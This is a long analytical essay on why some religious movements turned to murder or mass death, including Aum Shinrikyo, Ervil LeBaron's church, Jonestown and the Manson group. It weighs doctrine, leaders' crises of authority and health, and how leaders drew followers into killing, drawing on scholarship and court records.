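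In 1972 LeBaron published a "Message to a Covenant People", warning Joel and his congregation that disregarding LeBaron's authority was "an act of treason that carries the penalty of death in this world." That August, followers of LeBaron killed Joel at a house in Ensenada, Mexico, while Joel's 14-year-old son waited outside, according to Crime Library's *Killing for God*.

MEL Magazine traces the warning to blood atonement, but the quoted words are about treason and don't suggest that death would benefit Joel. Compared with Aum, mercy seems to have mattered less here and authority more. LeBaron's later targets fit this pattern. In 1977 two of his followers shot Rulon Allred, who led a rival polygamist group in Utah. LeBaron expected another of his brothers, Verlan, to attend the funeral and sent gunmen to kill him there, but they left when they saw the police. Investigation Discovery's *Inside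 Polygamous Cult Leader Ervil LeBaron’s Reign Of Terror* reports that LeBaron also used the doctrine against people who tried to leave or might expose him. Authorities believe he was responsible for dozens of murders, including those of one of his wives and two of his children.

LeBaron died in a Utah prison in 1981, leaving a text that named people he said deserved death. On one afternoon in June 1988, his followers, including some of his children, shot three former members and an eight-year-old girl in Texas. This is better evidence that a doctrine can cause violence than anything in the Aum case, because LeBaron, who had benefited from the earlier murders, had been dead for nearly seven years. The evidence is not conclusive, because the killers had grown up among these feuds and had grievances against the men who left.

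### Cause or excuse

Aum's first murder came before the sermon, whereas the threat in LeBaron's church came before any murder. In both groups, though, the leader had a practical problem before he had a doctrine that called for killing the person responsible. Taguchi was about to talk, and Joel would not submit. This suggests that the doctrine alone did not start the killing.

The doctrine is still more than an excuse, because a leader who wants someone dead needs people to do it. A doctrine like poa gives them a reason they can respect, and it remains available after the first crisis has passed. Hall (2001), in *Religion and Violence*, discusses the view that religion can amplify violence whose main causes lie elsewhere. That seems about right for Aum in 1989, but less so for the subway attack. The World Religions and Spirituality Project considers the attack more likely an attempt to disrupt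 the police than the opening of the cosmic war. Even if that was the aim, Aum had nerve gas available because it had spent years preparing for a war that its doctrine foretold. Hall also finds the amplification view less useful for religiously inspired revolutions and terrorist campaigns.

The two doctrines also differed in scope. LeBaron's applied to people over whom he claimed authority, and his victims were mostly rivals, relatives and former followers. Aum's applied to nearly everyone, and its members attacked commuters. This difference is consistent with a doctrine's content affecting who is killed, but two cases cannot establish a pattern.

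### The same beliefs in peaceful groups

Violent scripture is too common to explain much about why some groups kill. Asahara took part of his idea of a holy kingdom from the Kalacakra Tantra, a Buddhist text in which a future king defeats the infidels in a final war, but the Dalai Lama has given initiations based on the same text to enormous, peaceful crowds. All Mormon fundamentalists had access to Young's sermons, and very few of them have killed anyone.

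The closest comparison for Aum is Kofuku no Kagaku, a rival Japanese religion that competed with it for attention around 1990. Its leader, Ryuho Okawa, predicted a third world war in 1999, nuclear destruction in the Middle East and the loss of up to 70% of the world's population. *Millennialism with and without the violence* (2014) argues that Okawa's followers never came to see the catastrophe as necessary or welcome, and that their teaching became more optimistic as Aum's became darker. In 2013, group officials said the prophecies had been warnings to make people think. After Aum's violence they had a strong motive to say this, but the group did remain peaceful.

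The same paper describes other Japanese religions whose prophecies were violent at first and later softened. Sayo Kitamura, who founded Tensho Kotai Jingukyo in the 1940s, called Japan's rulers maggots and foresaw their world destroyed in flames. Japan's defeat in 1945 seemed to prove her right, her movement grew, and she turned to building a religious centre. Kofuku no Kagaku, which was also popular, gave Japan a glorious part in the coming age. Aum counted Japan among its enemies, demanded severe asceticism and failed to attract the numbers it wanted. Success may have made the other groups' doctrines milder, which would mean that doctrine depends partly on how well a group is doing. The paper covers only a few groups in one country, and its author already knew what had happened to each.

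A human role in the destruction it predicts is the best supported of the features that might separate a dangerous doctrine from a harmless one. Jehovah's Witnesses expect Armageddon, but they leave the fighting to God and refuse military service. Agonshu, Asahara's former religion, also predicted a crisis around 1999, and its members held rituals to prevent it. Aum expected its members to fight. But this feature may give little advance warning, because a leader who tells followers to start the war has nearly decided on violence already, and Aum's published texts were years behind its plans.

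The evidence that a near date for the end of the world signals violence is weak. Several peaceful Japanese groups shared Aum's 1999 deadline, and many Jehovah's Witnesses expected the end in 1975. Asahara repeatedly moved the date closer, which is more unusual and might be a better sign, but he did so when Aum was already making weapons.

A named enemy is hardly more informative if that enemy is a vast conspiracy. The International Institute for Counter-Terrorism's *The Anti-Semitism of Japan's Aum Shinrikyo* describes a tract, published two months before the subway attack, that accused Jews of seeking to conquer the world. Yet Aum's known targets were much closer to the group and included defectors, a lawyer and the judges in one of its court cases. Threats against particular people who stand in a leader's way look more serious, since Joel LeBaron died within months of one, but nobody has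 counted how many such threats are never carried out.

Shimazono's account also suggests looking at who can overrule the leader. Many Japanese religions revere their founders as more than human, but he thinks this becomes truly dangerous only when nothing limits the founder's power. Independent local branches and strong ties between members can limit that power. In Aum, members lived together but had weak ties to each other, and each depended directly on Asahara. He did not test the idea on a larger set of groups, but outsiders could look for these limits without access to a group's secret teachings.

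## Leaders in decline: illness, drugs, paranoia and lost authority

Even a founder whom nobody can overrule depends on followers' continued belief. A bishop or judge can stay in office after a bad year, but a charismatic leader must keep giving followers new evidence of special powers. Walliss, in *Charisma, Volatility and Violence*, repeats an example from Max Weber, the sociologist who developed the idea of charismatic authority. China's emperors claimed the favour of heaven, so a flood, a drought or a lost war could force an emperor to do public penance or even abdicate.

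### Dawson's theory

Dawson blames violence partly on leaders' mishandling of legitimacy crises, periods when their claim to special authority is in doubt. He thinks charismatic leaders face these crises almost constantly. He does not consider charisma itself dangerous, and armies, businesses and political parties all want it in their leaders.

Dawson traces the crises to four problems. The leader has to keep up an image, which is hard among people who see the leader every day. Followers project their own hopes onto the leader, who has to keep those hopes within bounds. A growing group needs officials and procedures, which take over some of the leader's power. The leader also needs new successes, because the effect of old ones fades. Growth is a success, but it puts distance between the leader and most members. Dawson argues that this distance inflates the leader's reputation and can encourage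 an unrealistic confidence in violence.

Johnson (1979) made a similar argument about Peoples Temple in *Dilemmas of Charismatic Leadership*, a year after the deaths at Jonestown. In Johnson's model, whatever a leader does to feel more secure creates a new insecurity. Members who depend on the leader for everything may come to resent that dependence. Recruitment brings in people who are less attached, and the lieutenants who manage them can become rivals. Jim Jones met the governor of California and a vice-presidential candidate, but Johnson suggests that these meetings may only have shown him how little power he had outside his church.

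A leader whose authority is slipping may demand greater sacrifices from members. Those who have already given up their savings and families find it hard to say the next one is too much, and eventually the leader has little left to ask for except their lives. Johnson thinks the rituals in which Peoples Temple members showed they were willing to die probably began as tests of loyalty. Whatever Jim Jones intended, the rituals made real suicide easier to accept.

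The leader may also get rid of moderates. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society describes leaders who resist their own staff by "crisis-mongering", keeping the movement in such turmoil that stable institutions cannot form and the leader stays indispensable. Once the moderates are gone, fewer people remain who would question an order to kill, and the targets may include people who know about earlier crimes.

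Moving to a remote place cuts members off from rival influences, but Johnson points out that it also requires the prophet to manage daily chores, such as washing the dishes. The group also loses the nearby opponents who helped to hold it together. The leader can compensate by exaggerating outside hostility, because nobody at the settlement has evidence against it. If a real threat then appears, members may believe they have nowhere to go.

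Naming enemies explains the group's failures and unites those who remain. It also makes an attack look like self-defence. Dawson describes groups that cast defectors and local critics as servants of Satan while secretly breaking the law to stockpile weapons. By then, a fairly minor outside threat can set off violence. He also finds that in the violent cases the leader at some point changes the doctrine to permit killing or suicide, and he thinks the authorities' actions matter much less after that.

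### How well the theory fits

Walliss compares the theory with the famous cases and finds a crisis of authority in nearly all of them. Some of these crises involved the exposure of a fraud. Aum Shinrikyo charged members a million yen to drink a vial of Shoko Asahara's blood and claimed that Kyoto University had found unique DNA in it. Tsutsumi Sakamoto, the lawyer whom Aum later murdered, discovered that the university had not done any such tests and threatened to sue for fraud.

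Other crises began with a humiliation. Luc Jouret, who led the Solar Temple with Joseph Di Mambro, was a popular lecturer on New Age subjects until a Canadian court convicted him over an attempt to buy a gun with a silencer. He received only a $1,000 fine and a year's probation, but his lecturing career collapsed and embarrassed members left. Police wiretaps recorded him complaining that he was tired and saying he wanted to leave the world.

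Walliss concludes that such crises were probably enough on their own to cause the deaths in only two cases, Heaven's Gate and the Ugandan Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God. In Peoples Temple, the Solar Temple and Aum, they combined with other pressures, usually real or imagined outside opposition.

The theory is hard to test. If charismatic leaders always face crises, leaders of peaceful groups face them too, and the difference between violent and peaceful groups must lie in how their leaders respond. But it is easy to call a response a mistake once people have died. Dawson also admits it is hard to say how much charismatic authority or separation from society is too much.

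### Two failed prophecies

The leaders of the Ugandan movement predicted the end of the world for the end of 1992, then for the end of 1995, and then for 31 December 1999. When that date passed, Credonia Mwerinde, the movement's prophet, announced that the Virgin Mary had moved the end to 17 March 2000. According to Walliss, this raised some members' spirits, but others wanted their donations back. Someone pushed a 96-page exercise book full of complaints under Mwerinde's office door. She told the other members that it contained "satanic things" and that she had burned it.

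Mwerinde promised that the Virgin would refund the money, and asked her priests to write down the names of the discontented. Witnesses said that the leaders called complainers to a meeting, and that nobody saw them again. The leaders said that the missing people had moved to another of the movement's properties or that the Virgin had taken them to heaven. On 17 March a fire killed the members who had gathered at the movement's church in Kanungu. Investigators later found hundreds more bodies buried at its other properties.

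Walliss takes this account from Ugandan investigations and calls the evidence patchy. If it is right, demands for refunds may have mattered more than the prophecy. Earlier prophesied dates, in 1992 and 1995, passed without any known massacre. The leaders could answer doubts by setting a new date, but they could not or would not pay refunds. Some accounts say they fled Uganda with the money, in which case the motive may have been mostly theft.

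Chen Tao's prophecy failed even more publicly. The group's leader, Hon-Ming Chen, a former teacher from Taiwan, had moved to the Dallas suburb of Garland with about 150 followers. He announced that God would appear on television across North America on 25 March 1998 and in person at Chen's house six days later. Reporters and police watched closely, partly because the Heaven's Gate suicides had happened a year earlier.

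When the broadcast did not appear, Chen told reporters they could regard his prophecy as nonsense. On 31 March he said God was now present in everyone there, and offered to let people stone or crucify him if they did not believe him, but nobody accepted. Many of his followers went back to Taiwan, and Chen moved to New York State with a smaller group.

Dawson includes Chen Tao among the cases in which careful handling by the authorities averted violence, citing an article by Lonnie Kliever, a scholar of religion. The police in Garland behaved sensibly, but "averted" is probably too strong, since there is no good evidence that the group was going to hurt anyone.

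Chen reinterpreted his prophecy, as many prophets do, but he also accepted the blame for its failure and let people leave. Mwerinde treated complaints as the work of Satan. The contrast fits Dawson's view that the leader's response matters more than the setback. But the groups' circumstances also differed. The Ugandan members had given the proceeds of their property to a movement that had disappointed them for years, while Chen's followers could fly home, and reporters from around the world were outside his house. With only two cases, we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

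### What is known about the leaders' health

A leader's decline could also lead to violence even if the leader loses no authority. Someone who expects to die soon has less to lose, and drugs or a brain injury can make a person suspicious and reckless. A case supports this explanation only if the decline was real and came before the group turned to violence.

Jones's drug use is well documented. Walliss, drawing on a 1998 book by Mary Maaga, reports that residents of Jonestown heard him slur his words over the loudspeaker and saw him stagger and sometimes urinate in public. A member who had not seen him for several months found that he had gained a lot of weight. He told her he had cancer, a heart condition, a lung fungus and a recurring fever of 105 degrees, and he was taking painkillers, tranquillisers and amphetamines. The autopsy contradicted his claims of serious illness, but it found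 the sedative pentobarbital at a level that might have killed someone without a tolerance.

Jones was talking about collective suicide before he moved to Guyana. Johnson, relying on press reports and an early book, says the subject first came up in California after eight members defected, and the first fake poisoning took place in San Francisco. The collapse of his health at Jonestown therefore did not give Jones the idea, though drugs may have made him more dangerous at the end. He may already have been using drugs in California, which makes their influence harder to judge.

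*Raven* (Reiterman and Jacobs, 1982) is a history of the Temple based on interviews, documents and hundreds of tapes recovered at Jonestown. In a preface added in 2008, Reiterman rejects the story that Jones was "a good man gone bad" and traces his cruelty and "madness" to his childhood in Indiana. He may be right, but a trait Jones had since childhood cannot explain why the killings happened in 1978. Reiterman's account of how Jones kept his position is more informative. Jones hid his condition from most members, and the aides who knew part of the truth were so committed or compromised that they made excuses for him.

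Di Mambro's illnesses seem to have been real. Walliss lists liver failure, cancer and diabetes, with diabetic fits and incontinence. But Di Mambro was also losing authority at about the same time. In 1990 his son Elie discovered that the spirits who appeared at the Solar Temple's rituals were stage effects, and began to tell people. Members left and demanded refunds. Nobody can separate the effect of Di Mambro's illness from that of the scandal.

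In Heaven's Gate, a leader's illness changed the doctrine. Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles had taught that a spacecraft would take their followers to heaven in their living bodies. Nettles died of cancer in 1985, leaving her body behind, and Applewhite then taught that the body was only a container for the soul. This made suicide easier to justify, but the group did not die by suicide for another twelve years. In the early 1990s his own health declined, he handed more responsibilities to his students, and he became convinced that he had cancer, though the autopsy found none. His followers believed that only he could lead them to heaven, so they had reason to fear being left behind if he died first.

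Asahara's reported illness came too late to explain Aum's turn to violence. The group had been murdering people since 1989, and former followers told the scholar Ian Reader that Asahara often looked ill in 1994. There were rumours in 1995 that he was dying of liver failure, but he lived until his execution in 2018.

Walliss says all but one of the leaders of these groups were ill or thought to be ill before the violence. The exception is Joseph Kibwetere, one of the Ugandan leaders, although there were rumours he had AIDS. This count does not cover David Koresh of the Branch Davidians, who was 33 and apparently healthy until federal agents shot him. It also combines real illness with false claims and rumours, which could have different effects. A leader who wrongly believes death is near may act as desperately as one who is dying, but a leader who invents an illness may just want sympathy.

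### New Vrindaban

New Vrindaban, a Hare Krishna commune in West Virginia, looks like a good test of the effect of a leader's decline, because its leader's head injury has an exact date. In October 1985 an angry devotee beat the leader, Kirtanananda, over the head with a steel rod. The injury seriously changed his mental state, and crime at the commune, including drug dealing, racketeering and sexual abuse, increased afterwards.

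But one of the two murders linked to the commune happened more than two years before the beating. Thomas Drescher, a devotee, killed Charles St. Denis, another member, in June 1983. In May 1986 he shot Steven Bryant, a former member who had been publicly accusing Kirtanananda of crimes. Kirtanananda pleaded guilty to racketeering in 1996 but denied ordering either killing.

Kirtanananda's brain injury cannot have caused the first murder. It might have contributed to the second, but Drescher had already killed once, and Bryant's accusations gave people at New Vrindaban a motive that did not depend on the injury. The beating also shows that at least one devotee was furious with Kirtanananda before he was injured.

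### The argument over diagnosis

Scholars in cultic studies complain that sociologists ignore leaders' psychological and medical problems. They argue that a leader's paranoia shapes the group's doctrine and habits. Members learn to see critics as persecutors, even if they aren't mentally ill themselves, and negotiating with outsiders becomes very difficult.

Dawson partly accepts the criticism, admitting that scholars of new religions have resisted explanations based on doctrine and leadership because they might sound like a return to blaming "cults" for everything. That is a poor reason to reject an explanation, and Dawson has since become more sympathetic to internal causes. Wessinger (2024) also considers the leader's psychology, arguing in *The Charisma of David Koresh* that Koresh's narcissistic attachment to his charisma was an important factor in his dealings with the FBI.

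The sociologists' better objection is that a diagnosis of the leader explains only one person's behaviour. Dawson (2009), in *Crises of Charismatic Legitimacy and Violent Behavior in New Religious Movements*, points out that a leader's greed, lust or instability does not explain why so many people obeyed. He also suspects that journalists concentrate on mad leaders partly because they may know nothing about the other members. Johnson goes further and treats most of Jones's decisions as ordinary attempts to hold on to power, but allows that Jones could have been disturbed and still have faced the same pressures as any other leader.

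Diagnosis after the fact is also too easy. A biographer who knows that a man ended up ordering hundreds of deaths will look for signs of it in his childhood and probably find some. If Jones had died of a heart attack in 1976, his faked healings might now be only a minor scandal. Johnson's account has the same weakness. Johnson calls it an after-the-fact interpretation and concedes that nobody can know whether Jones had the motives it suggests.

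An assessment made before the outcome is better evidence than one made afterwards. Wessinger reports that FBI behavioural scientists described Koresh's psychological problems to their superiors and told them how he was likely to react to an assault, but the officials went ahead with one. This suggests that a diagnosis can help people who are already dealing with an armed group, but it is weak evidence on whether psychologists could identify dangerous leaders in advance.

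Researchers rarely study ailing leaders of peaceful groups, which is the main gap in the evidence. Di Mambro was 70 when he died and Applewhite was 65, ages at which poor health is common. Founders often lead their movements until they die, so many peaceful groups must have had a seriously ill leader. The declines of two other leaders, for example, did not end in a massacre. A. C. Bhaktivedanta Swami Prabhupada, the founder of the Hare Krishna movement, was ill for months before his death in 1977. Chögyam Trungpa, a Tibetan Buddhist teacher with a large American following, drank very heavily for years and died in 1987.

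## How leaders got followers to kill: the Manson group and Aum Shinrikyo's first murders

Charles Manson and Shoko Asahara got their followers to kill for them. Manson's followers killed seven people on two nights in August 1969, and he stabbed none of them himself. Asahara was not there when Aum Shinrikyo members strangled Shuji Taguchi. Most of the evidence on how the two leaders did this comes from what the followers who obeyed them said in court or in prison interviews years later.

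### Life at Spahn Ranch

In the summer of 1969 Manson lived with about 20 followers, most of them young women, at Spahn Ranch, a horse ranch and old film set on the edge of Los Angeles. He was 34 and had spent about half his life in reformatories and prisons. *People v. Manson* (Vogel, 1976), an appeal court's opinion on the murder convictions, describes how Manson decided where members slept, what they wore and when they ate supper. Mothers did not look after their own children, because Manson wanted to free the children from their mothers' "ego". After supper he talked or sang to the group, and his followers came to see him as a kind of Christ. When Linda Kasabian joined in July, the others told her that they never questioned him.

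Manson talked about killing long before anyone died. He told Paul Watkins, whom he used as a recruiter, that loving people meant being willing to die for them and to kill them.

Manson ran the ranch as if it were under siege, though it was not remote and tourists came there to ride. He posted women as guards, linked the campsites by walkie-talkie and said that the Black Panthers, a militant Black political party, were watching. According to HowStuffWorks' *How the Manson Family Murders Worked*, he suspected an attack even when Black visitors came to ride. He had some reason to be afraid, because on 1 July he had shot Bernard Crowe, a Black drug dealer whom his follower Charles "Tex" Watson had cheated. Manson wrongly believed that he had killed Crowe and that Crowe was a Panther.

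Members often took LSD, which may have made Manson's claims about himself easier to believe. LSD explains less about the nights of the murders. Kasabian had taken it about 50 times since 1965, but testified that she used it at most once between May and August 1969. Watson later said he took amphetamines before the first night's killings.

Members also practised breaking into houses, which they called "creepy-crawling". A few of them, in dark clothes, would enter a stranger's home at night, move around while the owners slept and sometimes rearrange the furniture. They hurt nobody, but they got used to doing this. Kasabian testified that on the night of the first August murders, she thought she was going on another of these trips.

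Some writers think the prosecution exaggerated Manson's power. Crime Magazine's *The Manson Myth* describes him as a destitute parolee living among 15 to 20 other drifters, and blames the prosecutor, Vincent Bugliosi, for presenting him as a messiah. The criticism has some merit. Manson had not stabbed anyone, so Bugliosi needed to show that he commanded the group in order to convict him, and the killers had good reason to blame him. But some of the testimony about his authority came from members who took no part in the murders. One of them, Barbara Hoyt, said she had once obeyed a sexual demand because she was afraid of him.

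### From Hinman to the LaBiancas

A second appeal opinion, also called *People v. Manson* (1977), covers the murder of Gary Hinman, a music teacher who knew the group. In July 1969 Manson and several members discussed who might give them money, and Hinman came up because they thought he owned a house, stocks and bonds. On 26 July Manson told two members, Ella Bailey and Bill Vance, to get Hinman either to join or to sign over his property. Vance said he had better things to do and walked away. That evening Bailey saw Manson talking to Bobby Beausoleil, who had a knife, and Bruce Davis, who had a pistol. She then saw Beausoleil drive off with Susan Atkins, Mary Brunner and a fourth person.

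Hinman did not hand over the money. Manson came to the house and slashed Hinman's face with a sword, and Beausoleil later stabbed Hinman to death. The autopsy results in the 1977 *People v. Manson* opinion fit this account. Hinman had two stab wounds in the chest and a long cut through the left ear that a sword could have made. Beausoleil has told different stories about whether Manson ordered the killing. The killers wrote "Political Piggy" on the wall in Hinman's blood and added a paw print, apparently to make the police suspect the Panthers.

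On the evening of 8 August Manson told Kasabian that it was time for "Helter Skelter", his name for a coming race war. He told her to fetch a knife, a change of clothes and her driving licence, then go with Watson and do what Watson said. Manson gave Watson much fuller instructions. Watson wrote years later that Manson had told him to go to a house where the record producer Terry Melcher used to live and kill everyone in it. As Watson drove off with Kasabian, Atkins and Patricia Krenwinkel, Manson stopped the car and asked the women for "something witchy".

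If these accounts are right, only Watson had to agree to a massacre before the group left the ranch. By the time Kasabian saw what was happening, she was across the city with Watson, who had the gun and gave the orders. He shot Steven Parent, a teenager who was driving out as they arrived. Kasabian kept watch outside, heard screams, ran to the house and begged Atkins to make it stop. Atkins said it was too late. Watson, Atkins and Krenwinkel killed the actress Sharon Tate, who was eight months pregnant, and three of her friends. Back at the ranch, Manson asked whether they felt remorse. They said no, and he told them not to discuss the killings with anyone there.

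The next night Manson went with them, saying that the first killings had been too messy and he would show them how to do it. Steven Grogan came too, as did Leslie Van Houten, who had stayed behind the night before and later said she had wanted to be included. They drove around for some time, then stopped on Waverly Drive, outside a house next door to one Manson knew. According to Kasabian, he went inside and came back saying he had tied up a man and a woman. They were Leno LaBianca, a supermarket executive, and his wife, Rosemary. Having subdued the couple himself, Manson left only the killing to Watson, Krenwinkel and Van Houten. He sent the three in and told them not to let the couple know they were going to die.

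Manson then drove the others to the beach and told Kasabian to kill an actor she had met. He gave her a pocket knife, gave Grogan a gun and drove away. Kasabian says she deliberately took Grogan and Atkins to the wrong apartment, and nobody died. This account comes from her own testimony and makes her look good, but if it is true, one reluctant member could stop an order from being carried out once Manson and Watson were gone. She fled the ranch within days. Later that month, members killed Donald Shea, a ranch hand whom Manson suspected of helping the police.

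### The dispute over Manson's motive

According to Crime Library's *Charles Manson and the Manson Family*, the prosecutor, Vincent Bugliosi, did not have to prove a motive but considered it important, especially because Manson had not been at the Tate murders. He argued that Manson wanted to start Helter Skelter, Manson's name, taken from a Beatles song, for an uprising in which Black people would slaughter the white establishment. Manson taught that his followers would hide in a bottomless pit in Death Valley during the uprising, then come out and rule the world.

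Several witnesses besides Kasabian supported this. Dianne Lake, a member, said Manson had told the group that summer that they must be willing to kill "pigs", meaning rich whites, to help Black people start the revolution. Watkins recalled Manson predicting gruesome murders in Beverly Hills and Bel-Air, with writing in blood on the walls. He testified after the press had described the crime scenes, so hindsight may have influenced his memory. The killers also left the misspelt words "Healter Skelter" on the LaBiancas' refrigerator, which is evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory. Kasabian also testified that Manson gave her Rosemary LaBianca's wallet to leave where a Black person would find it and use the credit cards. She hid it in a petrol station toilet, and nobody found it for four months.

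The main rival theory is that the killers copied Hinman's murder in August in the hope that police would link the crimes, conclude that his murderer was still free, and release Beausoleil. Police had arrested Beausoleil on 6 August with one of Hinman's cars. Two days later the Tate killers wrote "Pig" on the front door in blood, much as Hinman's killers had done on his wall. The dates are the best evidence for this theory because they don't depend on anyone's honesty. The testimony for it is poor, because Atkins, Krenwinkel and Van Houten told the story only after the jury had convicted them, and their version cleared Manson and made the plan Kasabian's idea. The theory also doesn't explain the wallet, unless Manson wanted to throw suspicion on somebody else.

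A drug dispute is a plausible motive for Hinman's murder. Beausoleil has said that Hinman sold him bad mescaline, which he passed on to a motorcycle gang, and that he went to get the gang's money back. According to Bailey's evidence, Manson instead chose Hinman for his supposed wealth. The police at first suspected a drug deal behind the Tate murders too, because they found drugs in the house and at least one victim was a heavy user. Nobody has produced good evidence of a deal with Manson's group, and such a deal would not explain why the same people killed a grocer and his wife the next night.

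Manson also had a grudge connected with the Tate house. Melcher, who had lived there, had declined to record his music, and Crime Library reports that two people had sent Manson away from the property a few months before the murders. In his closing speech, reproduced by Famous Trials, Bugliosi called the house a symbol of the establishment's rejection of Manson. The grudge may explain the choice of house, but Melcher had already moved out, and Manson seems to have known it.

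These motives can all be partly true. Manson may have wanted to help Beausoleil and frighten Melcher, while telling his followers that they were starting a war he had predicted for months. The convictions don't settle his motive. Kasabian was the only witness who directly tied the defendants to the murders, and she had immunity from prosecution. California law requires other evidence to support an accomplice's testimony, but Vogel notes that slight evidence is enough. The court counted Manson's talk of Helter Skelter as part of that support, along with a gun he had used and leather thongs like those on Leno LaBianca's wrists. The evidence that Manson sent the killers is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any single motive.

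### Aum's first two deaths

Aum's path to murder began with a death that may have been an accident. In September 1988, a follower, Teruyuki Majima, died during training at the group's headquarters near Mount Fuji. According to an article from the International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA), he had started screaming and behaving wildly, and other members splashed him with water until he drowned. In a harsher account on Apologetics Index, a website about religious movements, Majima wanted to leave, and members hung him upside down for a long time and then plunged him into very cold water. Nobody was charged over his death.

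Aum was seeking legal recognition as a religion, and a scandal could have ruined its chances. Asahara called in his wife Tomoko, his mistress Hisako Ishii and several senior men. Danzig and colleagues quote one of the men, Kiyohide Hayakawa, who later testified that Asahara said publicity would make Aum lose its momentum and asked for their opinions. His wife suggested keeping quiet if they could make sure the death would never be discovered. Ishii and Hayakawa agreed. Asahara then asked the opinion of the members who had seen Majima die, and none of them objected.

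He had made his wishes plain without giving an order, and everyone he consulted had agreed to a crime. Three of the men burned the body in a fire meant for religious offerings. Ishii and other senior women crushed the bones, and Hayakawa and Kazuaki Okazaki scattered the ashes in a lake. Danzig and colleagues treat this as the leaders' first crime and a precedent for breaking the law whenever the mission seemed to require it.

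The secret soon began to spread. Sanae Ouchi, who was shocked to see the body burning, told her brother Toshihiro. Because members believed Asahara could read minds, she then confessed to him that she had talked. Asahara summoned Toshihiro, who admitted what he knew and promised to keep quiet. A few months later Asahara included him in the group that killed Taguchi.

Taguchi had been Majima's friend and, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, had taken part in the cover-up. When he decided to leave in February 1989, Asahara had him tied up in a container that, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice, Aum used for solitary training. Asahara asked Hayakawa, Okazaki, Ouchi, Hideo Murai and Tomomitsu Niimi what to do, then sent them to find out whether Taguchi still wanted to go. When they reported that he did, Asahara told them to kill him. They went back, strangled him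 with a rope and burned his body.

Ouchi explained at his own trial why it mattered that there were five of them. He said Asahara always sent several people to commit a crime, and they watched one another. Nobody wanted to be the one to break what looked like an agreement, and each man could tell himself that somebody else would object if the killing was wrong. Danzig and colleagues conclude that members took part in many crimes without any clear sense of having made a personal decision.

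### The Sakamoto murders and the doctor's cell

In October 1989 a weekly magazine began a series of articles about Aum, and hundreds of families called in. Many of them formed a victims' association, with Tsutsumi Sakamoto as their lawyer. He recorded a critical interview for a television station, which showed the tape to Aum without telling him. On 31 October he met Aum's representatives, hoping for an agreement. The meeting went badly, and he said he would make his findings public.

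Asahara told six men that the only option was to "poa" Sakamoto, and let them decide how. Murai, Hayakawa, Okazaki and Niimi had all helped to kill Taguchi. The two who had not were Satoru Hashimoto, Asahara's bodyguard and a martial arts expert, and Tomomasa Nakagawa, a young doctor who had been a monk for only two or three months. Hayakawa and Murai were competing with Okazaki for rank, which made it hard for any of the three to show hesitation.

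They planned to ambush Sakamoto on his way home and give him an injection that would make his death look natural. But 3 November was a public holiday and he stayed at home. Early the next morning the men broke into his apartment and killed him, his wife and their one-year-old son, having decided they could not leave witnesses. They buried the bodies in three prefectures.

A few days later Asahara called the killers together again. A senior aide read aloud from the criminal code, including the part that made their crime punishable by death. Nobody mentioned Sakamoto, but the men now knew that going to the police could get them hanged.

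Nakagawa was badly shaken, and Murai reported this to Asahara. Asahara had Nakagawa locked in a cell barely big enough to lie down in, where a screen played Asahara's sermons 24 hours a day. For a month Nakagawa saw only the two people who brought his food. He told Danzig and colleagues that by the end he was mentally stable. When they asked if the treatment had been effective, he answered that it had built up his trust in Asahara. Hashimoto was also very depressed, but Asahara took him in his arms instead. When the interviewers asked Nakagawa whether any of the later violence had troubled him, he said that, unfortunately, it had not.

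### How far to believe the killers

Anyone accused of murder has a reason to say that a leader controlled them. Kasabian received immunity for her testimony. Aum's members could blame Murai, whom an assassin stabbed to death in 1995, and Asahara, who never gave a coherent answer in court to what they said about him. Mori (2018), in *The Aum Shinrikyō Executions and a Society in Denial*, thinks Asahara had suffered a mental collapse by the time of his trial.

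Danzig and colleagues acknowledge that their informants might have blamed orders to excuse themselves, which they call the "Nuremberg defence". They answer that the informants spoke long after being convicted, often admitted personal responsibility, and gave accounts of their orders that matched more objective reports. They conclude that the main participants in Aum's weapons programmes mostly did as they were told. The point about timing is weaker than it looks, because Nakagawa described his cell in October 2010, when he still had something to gain. Japan's Supreme Court did not reject his final appeal until November 2011.

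Even so, he did not make the strongest case for himself. A man seeking mercy would be unlikely to say that later attacks had left him untroubled. He also had little reason to expect that a claim of brainwashing would save him. *A Guilty Verdict for the Last Aum Defendant*, a 2015 article by a journalist who attended many of the hearings, reports that Japanese courts had refused to reduce sentences on those grounds. Mori visited six of the condemned men, including Nakagawa, Niimi, Hayakawa and Okazaki, and all six said they deserved to die. People can follow an order and still be responsible for what they do. The planners of the Sakamoto murders followed Asahara's order, but they chose the method themselves and decided to kill a baby.

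### What the two leaders had in common

Both leaders checked who was willing before sending people to kill. Manson approached Vance, who refused, and then used others. Asahara asked for opinions and could see who went along. Both later relied on people who had already taken part in a killing. Four of the five men who killed Taguchi also went to Sakamoto's apartment. Atkins went to both Hinman's house and Tate's, and Watson and Krenwinkel killed on both August nights.

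Newcomers tended to bring something useful. Manson told Kasabian to bring her driving licence, and Asahara probably wanted Nakagawa for his medical training. The newcomers were also the ones who wavered. Kasabian tried to stop the killing and then ran away, while Nakagawa and Hashimoto were the most distressed of the Sakamoto killers. With so few people this may be chance, but it suggests that past participation predicted obedience better than devotion alone.

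Manson sent women to all three houses, whereas Asahara kept women out of the murders but let them help hide Majima's death. Fumihiro Joyu, a former Aum leader, told Danzig and colleagues that Asahara did not trust women with secrets.

Smaller crimes came before murder in both groups. Break-ins and thefts gave Manson's followers practice. In Aum, hiding one death created a reason for the next, because Taguchi could expose the cover-up. Concealment is the more worrying pattern, because a group that has hidden a death has reason to fear every member who knows and wants to leave, whereas many people who steal cars never hurt anyone.

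Shared guilt then made leaving harder for the killers too. Danzig and colleagues think the murders drew Aum's leaders closer together, because they shared a secret, had gone unpunished, and could each incriminate the others. Okazaki still left, running off with $1.5 million of Aum's money in early 1990. But he couldn't easily denounce Asahara without exposing himself, and instead he bargained for a share of the money in return for his silence.

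Manson had no comparable hold on his followers. He told them not to talk but couldn't enforce this once they were gone. In October 1969 police raided the group's new base near Death Valley and found two girls trying to escape. One of them, Beausoleil's girlfriend Kitty Lutesinger, remembered hearing that Atkins had been involved in Hinman's murder, according to Lewitt Hackman's *Charles Manson Fifty Years Later Part II The Investigation* (2021). The police moved Atkins to a women's jail in Los Angeles, where she told other inmates about the Tate killings.

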